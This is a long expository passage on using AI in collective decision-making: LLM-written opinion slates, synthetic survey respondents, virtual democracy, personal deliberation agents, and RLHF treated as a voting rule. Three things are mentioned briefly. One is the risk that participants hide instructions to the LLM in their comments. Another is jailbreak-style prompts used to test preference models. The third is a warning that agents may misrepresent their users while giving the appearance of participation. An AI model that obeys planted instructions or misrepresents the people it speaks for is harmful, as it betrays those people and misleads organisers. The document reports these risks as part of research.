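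*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) objects to the "balanced" part of the rule because it forces redundant statements into a small slate. In the example, the rule requires three statements for the broad right, when one would tell a reader what its supporters want. But a slate with one statement for each position would make the 60 look no more numerous than the 20. Repetition is less wasteful if the statements give different reasons for the same policy. Alternatively, the organiser could print each position once, with the number of people matched to it.

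Fish and colleagues count a slate as representing someone only if one of its statements captures that person's whole viewpoint. They argue that adding up how much the person agrees with each statement would instead favour vague, inoffensive statements.

### The abortion slate

In August 2024 Fish and colleagues tried the method on American opinion about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents through an online platform, in a sample that matched the population on gender and voting in the 2020 election. Participants explained their views at length and rated how well each of five example statements captured their viewpoint, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

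GPT-4o performed both queries. To check its predictions, the researchers hid one of a participant's five ratings and had the model predict it from their other answers. Over 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. This fell to 83% when both ratings were for the same statement, so the predictions reflected more than how popular each statement was.

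Writing statements for a group was harder. GPT-4o could draft a statement for people who thought alike, but it was poor at finding such a group among 100 people. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to form several possible groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five statements on the final slate were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The other expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship and reducing its frequency by other means. The researchers then asked a fresh sample of 100 people how well each statement captured their view, and matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Fifty-four people said their matched statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one person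 rated their matched statement below "well".

This is a good result, but the figure of 84 describes how people felt about one statement out of five, not the slate as a whole. The median rating across all statements in the survey was only "moderately", as expected when statements contradict one another.

The elaborate procedure also did only a little better than a single prompt. The same people rated five statements that GPT-4o wrote after reading all the original responses at once. Of the 100 people, 78 gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings, six fewer than with the elaborate procedure, and three rated it below "well". In a sample of this size, a difference of six could be due to chance.

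Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with grounds to object, meaning groups that would have preferred a statement from the rival slate in the sense that balanced justified representation requires. The largest had five members, who wanted abortion to be a crime in all cases. The largest group with such an objection to the single-prompt slate had nine. A violation would have required 20, but the test covered only the five statements on the other slate, and a different statement might have united more people. For important uses, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and rejecting the slate if any of those statements reveals a violation.

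### Large populations

A single prompt can hold a hundred long survey responses but not a million, and the guarantee can become impractical if the LLM can consider only part of the population at a time. Fish and colleagues prove that when each writing query covers at most an eighth of the people, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the population. Their proof relies on a strange case in which every small set of people has a statement that its members love and nobody else likes.

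Real opinions are more orderly, and someone who knows how religious and how liberal a person is can usually guess many of their other views. When opinions have limited complexity of this kind, random samples are enough to produce a representative slate with high probability. The necessary sample size does not depend on the size of the population, so a national consultation needs no larger a sample than a city's. The sample can still be large, because the bound on its size grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so going from five statements to ten multiplies the bound by at least 16.

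### What the guarantee requires when predictions err

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that these guarantees depend on whether LLMs can capture the structure of people's preferences. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), works out what can still be guaranteed when LLMs capture that structure imperfectly.

They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Each person gets an equal share of the words, and a group can pool its shares to include a statement. With 80 people and 160 words, everyone has two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The procedure first looks for statements that enough people would give the top rating. When it can find no more, it lowers the required rating by one level and tries again. A fixed cut-off no longer shuts out small groups, but a group of four would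 have only eight words to express its view.

Four numbers describe the LLM's errors:

- *β* is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- *δ* is how far a newly written statement may fall below the rating it was supposed to achieve.
- *γ* is the smallest share of the possible supporters that a newly written statement attracts, so 1 is perfect.
- *μ* allows for the LLM's tendency to write less than the limit permits. It is 1 if the LLM makes full use of the available length.

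The original guarantee protects any group large enough to be entitled to a statement. The new one protects only groups at least 1/(*γμ*) times that minimum size. Even a group that large has a valid complaint only if every member rates the same statement missing from the slate at some level *θ* or higher and rates their matched statement below *θ* − (2*β* + *δ*).

Suppose predictions are never more than one point off, each new statement attracts at least 80% of the supporters it could, and there are no other errors. A group that would have needed 20 members now needs 20/0.8 = 25, and its matched statements must fall more than two points below the level of the missing one. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can protect better against errors in ratings.

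This guarantee is fragile because *β* is the largest prediction error, not the average. On a scale from 0 to 6, a single prediction that is off by three points makes 2*β* equal to 6. No rating can fall more than six points below another, so the guarantee then rules nothing out. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion survey therefore doesn't show that the slate met even the weaker standard. In computer simulations, violations were much smaller than the worst case allows, which suggests that the method can work well without a useful guarantee.

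Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green. Its slates received average ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when GPT-4o was asked for a proportional slate in one prompt. A version that chose five statements of any length did worse than the full system despite using two to three times as many words, partly because some people's views fitted none of the five.

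However, these ratings came from GPT-4o, not people, using a more expensive method than the one that had guided the writing. The two methods' predictions correlated only weakly, so at least one method must often be wrong. Boehmer and colleagues warn that biased predictions could distort a slate and that participants could hide instructions to the LLM in their comments. They intend the system only to inform political decisions.

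### Describing a disagreement and settling it

A legislature can pass only one law on assisted dying, and a slate does not determine which. If the 100 people in the example voted on their slate, the 60 who want a broad right would win under almost any majority rule. The 20 opponents would have a fifth of the slate but no influence on the law. Giving a minority some power over a single decision requires a different kind of rule, such as one based on the proportional veto core, which limits what a majority can impose.

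A slate can also leave out the best compromise. In the earlier example of ten people, nine could accept the narrow law, but it was nobody's own view. A slate of five would give three statements to the six secular members and two to the four religious members. The narrow law would not appear, because the procedure selects statements that match people's views, not ones they could accept. An organiser who needs a decision could use the slate to explain the disagreement, then ask separately what people would accept.

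*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. The paper compares ten ways of combining opinions and finds a similar tension between representing people and producing a result that can be acted on. The balance depends on who writes the candidate statements and who chooses among them.

The tension largely disappears when the decision calls for several items. In a deliberative poll, hundreds of participants may propose questions for the experts, but there is time for only a few. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) examined whether the questions put to experts in past deliberations on democratic reform and AI had represented the participants. They compared the moderators' choices with questions that an algorithm selected from the participants' proposals, and with new questions written by LLMs. Both alternatives were generally more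 representative than the moderators' choices, and neither was always better.

De and colleagues used a question's similarity to the one a participant had proposed to estimate how much that participant would value it. Similar wording is an imperfect guide to what people want answered, since someone may care more about a question they had not thought of. When an algorithm's selection of participants' questions scores about as well as new questions written by an LLM, keeping the participants' own words has the advantage that people can see whose question the experts are answering.

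## AI models that answer for people

In all the methods described so far, people write, rate or vote themselves, even if software does the rest. A synthetic respondent is an AI model that answers a survey in place of a person. Researchers use synthetic respondents to test questionnaires and to fill in for groups with few real respondents, and some use them to replace the survey altogether. The designs differ in what the model knows about the person and in whether that person has any say in what it does.

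| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | A description, such as "a retired woman of 70 with a degree", and a survey question | The answer such a person might give |
| Personal simulation | One person's interview, or their answers to other questions | A prediction of that person's answer |
| Personal agent | One person's interview and instructions | Arguments, rankings or proposals on that person's behalf |

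### Right on average and wrong about groups

Demographic prompts are the cheapest design because nobody has to take part. Ratto (2026, *When LLMs Speak for Groups*) tested them on three leading LLMs, using ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

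A model that exaggerates a real difference in opinion can predict people's answers less accurately than the group's average would. Suppose eight people rate a law on assisted dying from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and a model also answers for each of them.

| | Four younger people | Four older people | Mean of all eight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
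| Synthetic answers | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1 |

The model's overall mean is correct, but the gap between the groups' means is 2 points instead of 0.5, and the model is off by 0.75 points for each group. Predicting the overall mean of 3 for both groups would be off by only 0.25. The model's answers also vary too little overall, as the lower standard deviation shows, because it makes everyone in a group agree. It leaves out older people who strongly support the law and younger people who strongly oppose it. An organiser relying on these answers would think the disagreement was between generations, when most of it was within them.

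Ratto found that models enlarged group differences on some topics, shrank them on others and rarely identified which groups differed most. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found exaggeration for nearly every combination of question and group, while *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models flattened differences in surveys on inequality and national identity. Pew Research Center's experiment with "digital twins" of survey-takers produced especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). Because the direction of the error depends on the topic and the model, an organiser can't apply a standard correction.

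Making a model better at predicting individuals can make its estimate of the group's overall opinion worse. Suppose 70% of a group think vaccines are safe and the model knows nothing else about its members. Predicting that everyone thinks so gets the most individuals right (70%), but the synthetic survey will show 100% agreement. If the model instead answers "safe" at random 70% of the time, the total will be about right, but it will match only about 58% of individuals (0.7² + 0.3²). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found this kind of conflict in practice. On vaccine safety, one model predicted universal agreement and another predicted much more scepticism than people expressed.

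Correct averages also do little to explain why people disagree. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, cites a study in which the model's averages were fairly close to those of real respondents. But 48% of the regression coefficients, which estimate how each characteristic relates to people's answers, differed significantly from those in the human data.

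### How many real people a model is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure a model's accuracy in real respondents. A model is worth *r* respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a random sample of *r* people:

*r* = *V*/*G*

where *V* is the variance of one random person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error. If opinion on a yes-or-no question splits 60–40, *V* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is typically off by 10 percentage points has a *G* of 0.1² = 0.01, so it is worth 24 people.

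Answers from each of the sixteen models tested were as informative as those of 6 to 23 human respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. Adding synthetic respondents does not raise these figures, because even ten thousand answers from one model repeat the same underlying error.

Combining several models hardly helps either. All sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents on the older surveys, compared with 23 for the best single model. When the best model was off by more than five points, the next best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

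Bang and colleagues' results on subgroups are more encouraging than Ratto's. Their strongest model estimated a group's answers as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members, while using the survey's overall result as the estimate was as accurate as surveying 15. The studies used different models and questions, and Bang and colleagues asked for percentages directly instead of having the model play individual people. A strong model can evidently beat the overall average, but an organiser cannot assume that a particular model will. When the researchers gave the strongest model the real overall result, its estimates became as accurate as a survey of 163 respondents. Getting that result requires surveying real people, so this method can make a survey more informative but cannot replace it.

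On surveys of populations with less presence online, such as those in Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 people. A tenth of the questions produced half of its squared error, and nobody can rule out in advance that a question about assisted dying is one of them.

Testing a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents is a safer use of AI models, because real people still answer the final version. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) recorded its predictions before the survey took place. Ranking 22 questions by their average answer gave a fairly similar order for simulated respondents and real people (a correlation of 0.71), but the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did.

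### Simulating one person

A model should predict someone's answers better if it knows more than their age and education. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The same people also took the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart. In the study's revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted answers that the researchers had withheld from it.

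| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Anyone could match 59.3% of the answers without knowing who was answering. The best simulations matched 72.8%, and people's consistency with their own answers was 79.5%. The simulations therefore covered two thirds of the distance between the baseline and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points), while demographic descriptions covered about a twentieth. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, which makes the simulations look more reliable than they are because it includes the matches anyone could get.

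The richer information also made accuracy more equal across education groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers removed 80% of each two-hour interview, with the model still matching 67.1% of answers.

The simulated population was still too uniform and too partisan. The standard deviation of the answers was 70% of the real one in simulations based on demographic descriptions, and 87% in those based on interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.38 in the best simulations and 0.57 in the demographic ones. An algorithm looking for agreement across party lines would therefore find less of it among the simulations than among the people.

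In economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, no simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone. The interviews recorded people's stated preferences, which helped predict their other stated preferences but not their behaviour.

Simulating how people change their minds may be even harder. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from participants' first survey answers, gave them summaries of both sides and had them debate in groups of six. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57% to 59%. Among the agents, it fell from 47% to about 45% with one model and from 69.5% to about 45% with another, so both simulations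 ended with a majority for stopping construction when the real panel favored resuming it.

### Virtual democracy

Some decisions recur too often, or are too urgent, for anyone to hold a vote each time. A hospital with a donor kidney can't wait for patients, doctors and the public to meet. In virtual democracy, models of these stakeholders vote for them:

1. Each person judges a set of example cases.
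2. Software fits a separate model to each person's choices.
3. When a new case arises, every model ranks the options as it predicts its person would.
4. A voting rule combines the rankings.

This example uses only two features of the hard pair from the repeated kidney studies, years of life gained and years of waiting. Patient A would gain 10 years of life and has waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years and has waited three. If each model gives a patient one point for every year of life gained and *w* points for every year of waiting, A scores 10 + 5*w* and B scores 20 + 3*w*.

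| Stakeholder | *w* | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | 8 | 50 | 44 | A |
| Nurse | 6 | 40 | 38 | A |
| Surgeon | 3 | 25 | 29 | B |

A gets the kidney by two votes to one. If the software had estimated the nurse's *w* at 4 instead of 6, B would have scored 32 to A's 30 and received the kidney. Errors like this matter most in close cases, where people's own choices are also least consistent.

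With hundreds of stakeholders, random errors in the models would largely cancel out, but shared errors would not. If the designer leaves out whether a patient has dependents, no model can take this into account, however much the stakeholders care about it. Models also go out of date. If someone changes their mind about dependents, a model fitted to their earlier choices will still vote according to their old view.

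Virtual democracy has some advantages over asking one LLM which patient should get the kidney. Each person has an identifiable vote, and if the models are as simple as these, people can check the weights and object to them. Stakeholders can also test a model on new cases before the hospital relies on it.

### Judging a representative by the outcome

A representative may not need to copy a person exactly. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a good digital representative is one that leads to an equally good outcome for the participants. Let *ω* be the outcome when the real person takes part and *ω*′ the outcome when the representative does. The representative's error is

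max E[difference between *Q*(*ω*) and *Q*(*ω*′)], taken between their expected values,

where *Q* gives the value of an outcome to each participant, and the maximum covers every decision procedure and every *Q* under consideration. A representative can use quite different words and still have an error of zero.

The test compares the average value of the outcomes with and without the real person, in the case where the two averages differ most.

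Researchers used data from the Habermas Machine experiments to test whether language models could stand in for participants. They trained models to write each participant's critique of a draft statement, using the person's original opinion, and gave the machine these critiques instead of the real ones. Even when trained models replaced everyone in a group, the final statements scored about as well on predicted agreement as those based on real critiques. Models without this training did worse.

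The scores came from another model, not from the participants. An equal outcome can also mean that the person had little influence to begin with. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, it made little difference which model wrote it, probably because the machine tended to disregard outlying critiques. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model endorsed the draft, while the larger one kept the objection. If the machine ignores the objection anyway, both models pass the test, even though only the larger one represented the participant's view. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulation and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

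### Agents that deliberate for people

A personal agent differs from a simulation because the person knows about it and can tell it what to do. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that interview people and then argue for them in a group. The 746 American participants divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy, using each of three processes:

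- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With pluralistic agents, the participant's own agent interviewed them and took their place in the debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated direct discussion 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% is consistent with the results of a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, but on the ten-point scale the agents closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, or just over half.

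Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their judgments of accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap. They may have valued speaking for themselves. They also changed their own budgets slightly more in direct discussion, by an average of 15.4 points compared with 13.9. The experiment did not include discussion with other humans, and participants split evenly when asked how they thought it would compare with using an agent.

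In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated debates, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to each simulated person's preference. The similarity score is 100 minus half the total difference between the two budgets. For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

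Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of any of the four other models. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. No humans took part in these debates, but the results suggest that giving everyone an agent would not give everyone equal influence. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better model, may get more of what they want. Limiting how often an agent can speak might help, but the researchers have not tested this.

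On *Habermolt*, a public platform, agents can act while their users are away. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and periodically joins debates that it judges its notes cover well enough. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement and ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze rule picks a winner. Users can edit all of this at any time.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed users about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after interviews, though only 33 opinions followed such an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the opinions partly reflected the language model's usual position on the topic.

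Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. Correcting an agent's notes changes only its future contributions, so users with the most active agents have the most past contributions to correct.

### Whether predicted consent is consent

Even if a model correctly predicts that someone would accept the narrow law on assisted dying, that person has not yet accepted it. Consent is something people do, and it changes what others may do to them. They can refuse, set conditions or change their minds. For example, a doctor has to ask a patient before operating, even when certain that the patient would agree.

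Greater accuracy would not remove this difference. People in Park and colleagues' study repeated their answers two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so a model might one day predict someone's next answer better than their last answer does. Even then, a patient's signature on a consent form would authorise an operation in a way that a model's prediction would not.

The case for prediction is better when people are absent. An imperfect estimate of their views may be fairer than counting only those who turn up. Pollsters already make such estimates when they weight the answers of older respondents to stand for older people who did not reply. Relatives do something similar when they tell a doctor what an unconscious patient would have wanted. But pollsters who weight answers claim only to estimate opinion, and relatives speak for the patient because the patient can't. Most people missing from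 a consultation could answer if the organiser made more effort to reach them.

People can also consent to a procedure without approving each decision, as they do when they let a committee act for them. Someone gives a model of their views some authority if they have tested it, agreed to its use and kept the power to overrule it, but not if their age and income were merely put into a prompt. Even with an agreement, silence is weak evidence of approval. The Habermolt users who never revised an opinion may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The platform's developers warn that agents could misrepresent people while creating "the appearance of broad participation".

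The authorisation a prediction needs depends on its consequences. If a model wrongly predicts which draft statement someone would prefer, the group may get a worse draft, but its members can still vote against it. A hospital that uses models to cast votes on who receives a kidney needs its stakeholders' agreement beforehand and regular checks of the results, since nobody can reverse a transplant. No model's answer should count in deciding whether a particular patient wants help to die, however accurately it predicts that patient's views.

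## Training one preference model on many people's choices

Virtual democracy fits a separate model to each person and applies a voting rule to the models' predictions. Chatbot developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one preference model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write responses that this model scores highly. When the people making the choices disagree about values, the fitting method acts as an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

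### From choices to scores

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Software gives each response a score, choosing the scores that best predict people's choices.
3. Developers train the chatbot to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

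The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response X to response Y is

*P*(X over Y) = exp(*r*(X)) / (exp(*r*(X)) + exp(*r*(Y)))

where *r* is a response's score and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Nothing in the formula depends on who is choosing. It treats disagreement as random error around a single scale that everyone shares, much like the errors in guessing the weight of an ox.

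### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose 100 people judge three answers to the question "Should assisted dying be legal?" X argues for legalisation, Y sets out both sides and Z declines to answer. Fifty-five rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 45, who oppose legalisation, rank them Y, Z, X. Everyone compares every pair. If Z's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.99 for X and 1.52 for Y.

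| Comparison | People's choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 55% | 37% |
| X over Z | 55% | 73% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong percentage for every pair, and puts Y above X although 55 people prefer X. It does match each response's average win rate: X wins 55% of its comparisons, Y wins 72.5% and Z wins 22.5%, both in the data and in the predictions. The best fit always matches these averages, and a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses by how often they win overall, as the Borda count does. Here Y gets 145 Borda points, X 110 and Z 45.

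Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for evenly sampled pairs and explained what it means for RLHF. Their proof also assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. If developers sample some responses more often than others, a response's rank depends more on how often it beats those responses. In the example, X would come first if Z made up less than a tenth of the sampled responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Doing so would also put X first, because a majority prefers it to each of the others.

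Putting Y first suits a developer who wants an answer that few people strongly object to, since everyone ranks Y first or second, while 45 people would rather have no answer at all than X. It is a problem if the developer claims that the chatbot gives the answer most people prefer, or if ranking Z above X doesn't show how much people dislike X. For example, Z might be a slightly clumsier version of Y, and the Borda count can reward a position just for appearing twice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

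Training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised version of step 3, the chatbot's chance of giving a response is proportional to its original chance multiplied by exp(*s* × score), where *s* is the strength of the training. If the chatbot originally gave X and Y equally often, it would give Y 1.7 times as often as X when *s* is 1, and 14 times as often when *s* is 5.

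### Hidden differences between raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the preference model, such as who is choosing. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to each of the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, but 80% of the comparisons favor answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

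No amount of comparison data can solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method of turning pooled comparisons into scores fails, for some populations, to rank responses by their average value. A method can succeed in special cases, such as when people's ratings vary around the average in the same way for every response. That condition doesn't hold for Pell Grants, which matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others.

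Distributional preference learning is meant to reveal such differences. It estimates a spread of scores for each response, so a response that some people love and others hate has a wide spread even if its average is unremarkable. The researchers summarise the result for a whole dataset as

*r*² = variance between responses' average scores / (that variance + average variance within responses)

An *r*² near 1 means that the responses themselves explain most of the variation in scores, and a lower value points to hidden differences.

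The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. For one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness choices, 0.77 on the harmlessness choices and 0.53 on the two together. The lower value for the combined data revealed the mixture, even though the method had no labels showing which criterion each rater had used.

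The researchers also tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary preference model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the new method, which judged each response by the bottom 1% of its spread of scores, cut this to 13%. Accuracy at predicting which response people would find more helpful fell from 68% to 66%.

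These raters had different instructions, which is a much simpler difference than a moral disagreement. Judging a response by the low end of its range of scores also gives more weight to whoever likes it least. That makes sense when the response explains how to build a weapon, but on assisted dying it would count against any answer that takes a side.

### When the model overrules everyone

In practice, a preference model has to score responses that nobody has rated, so it learns which features people like and calculates scores from those, rather than learning a separate score for each response. This creates a new problem, which appears even in the simplest kind of model, a weighted sum of features. Suppose 100 people compare four answers about assisted dying that differ in how strongly they argue for legalisation and how clearly they are written.

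| Answer | Advocacy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Strong case | 4 | 100 |
| Moderate case | 3 | 100 |
| First neutral draft | 0 | 0 |
| Second neutral draft | 0 | 1 |

Sixty people prefer more advocacy and 40 prefer less. When two answers have equal advocacy, everyone prefers the clearer one, so all 100 prefer the second neutral draft, which is clearer than the first. But the best-fitting model scores the second draft slightly lower because the model gives clarity a small negative weight.

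This happens because the same 60 people choose the strong case over both the moderate case and the neutral drafts, although the gap in advocacy between the strong case and the neutral drafts is four times as wide. A weighted sum would predict a much bigger majority across the wider gap. Penalising clarity lowers that prediction because the two cases for legalisation are clearer than the neutral drafts. The improved fit on those pairs outweighs the error on the pair that everyone agrees about.

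Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the Bradley–Terry model and many similar ways of fitting weighted sums can violate the Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem, which requires the ranking to respect unanimous preferences. These methods can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the ranking to match the majority's choice on every pair whenever those choices form a coherent ranking that the model can express. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the unanimity result to more complex models.

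Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions, based on counting the head-to-head majorities each response wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that reduces violations without eliminating them. The proofs show that violations are possible, but they don't establish how often violations occur in commercial systems.

### The worst-case loss in welfare

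Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average welfare a method can lose by relying on comparisons. They define a method's distortion as

distortion = best achievable average welfare / average welfare under the method

in the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose up to half of the welfare that was available.

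They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, that people choose according to their own Bradley–Terry models, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. *β* measures how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. If *β* is 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. For large *β*, the bounds are roughly as follows.

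| Method | Without a limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least *β*/2 | at least *β*/2 |
| RLHF | at least *β*, at most a multiple of *β*² | grows at least exponentially with *β* |
| Nash learning | *β*/2 | *β*/2 |

"Drift" is how far training moves the chatbot from its original behaviour. When drift is limited, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best chatbot within that limit. RLHF's distortion can then be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not selected for comparison independently of each other.

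When *β* is 4.6, the exact lower bound is about 2.35, so in some populations no method that asks each person for one comparison can secure more than about 43% of the available welfare. Nash learning reaches this bound, so it is the best possible method by this standard. The bounds describe the worst populations, but an ordinary one may lose much less. They also assume that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, which can't be checked with any set of comparisons.

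### Proposed alternatives

Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot so that, on average, its responses win at least half of head-to-head comparisons with those of any rival chatbot, instead of giving each response a single score. Without a limit on how far the chatbot can drift from its starting point, this matches an old voting rule called maximal lotteries, which can pick an option at random, with probabilities based on the sizes of the majorities. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always picks it, so in the earlier example it would pick X. In the cycle over assisted dying laws, where majorities of 67, 68 and 65 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would pick A 36% of the time, B 30% and C 34%. No other option or mixture would beat this lottery on average. Random choice suits a chatbot better than a legislature, but two people who ask the chatbot the same moral question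 may get opposite answers.

Other proposals collect different data. If each person makes only one comparison, 100 indifferent people can look the same as two camps of 50 with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then favour responses acceptable to everyone over those that please one camp and upset the other.

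Developers can also train several preference models, each representing a different pattern of opinion. The chatbot might then show several answers, as a slate does, or use the model closest to the user's own views. Using the closest model would please more users, but it could keep them from seeing arguments they disagree with.

### A constitution from the public

A developer can also ask the public for principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI model judges responses against a written list of principles, and developers use its judgments for training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of anonymous raters.

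For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for AI behaviour and vote on one another's proposals on Polis. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers selected proposals by their votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the resulting constitution.

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

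These differences are hard to trace to particular principles because, as *C3AI* points out, researchers had not yet tested how closely such models follow each one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Selecting principles with a bridging score can protect against some of that, but the score doesn't determine which principle should prevail when two conflict. For example, someone might want a chatbot to be both impartial and compassionate, and a question about assisted dying could force it to choose.

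### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to revise an existing set of rules, the Model Spec, which the company publishes to describe how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each participant ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

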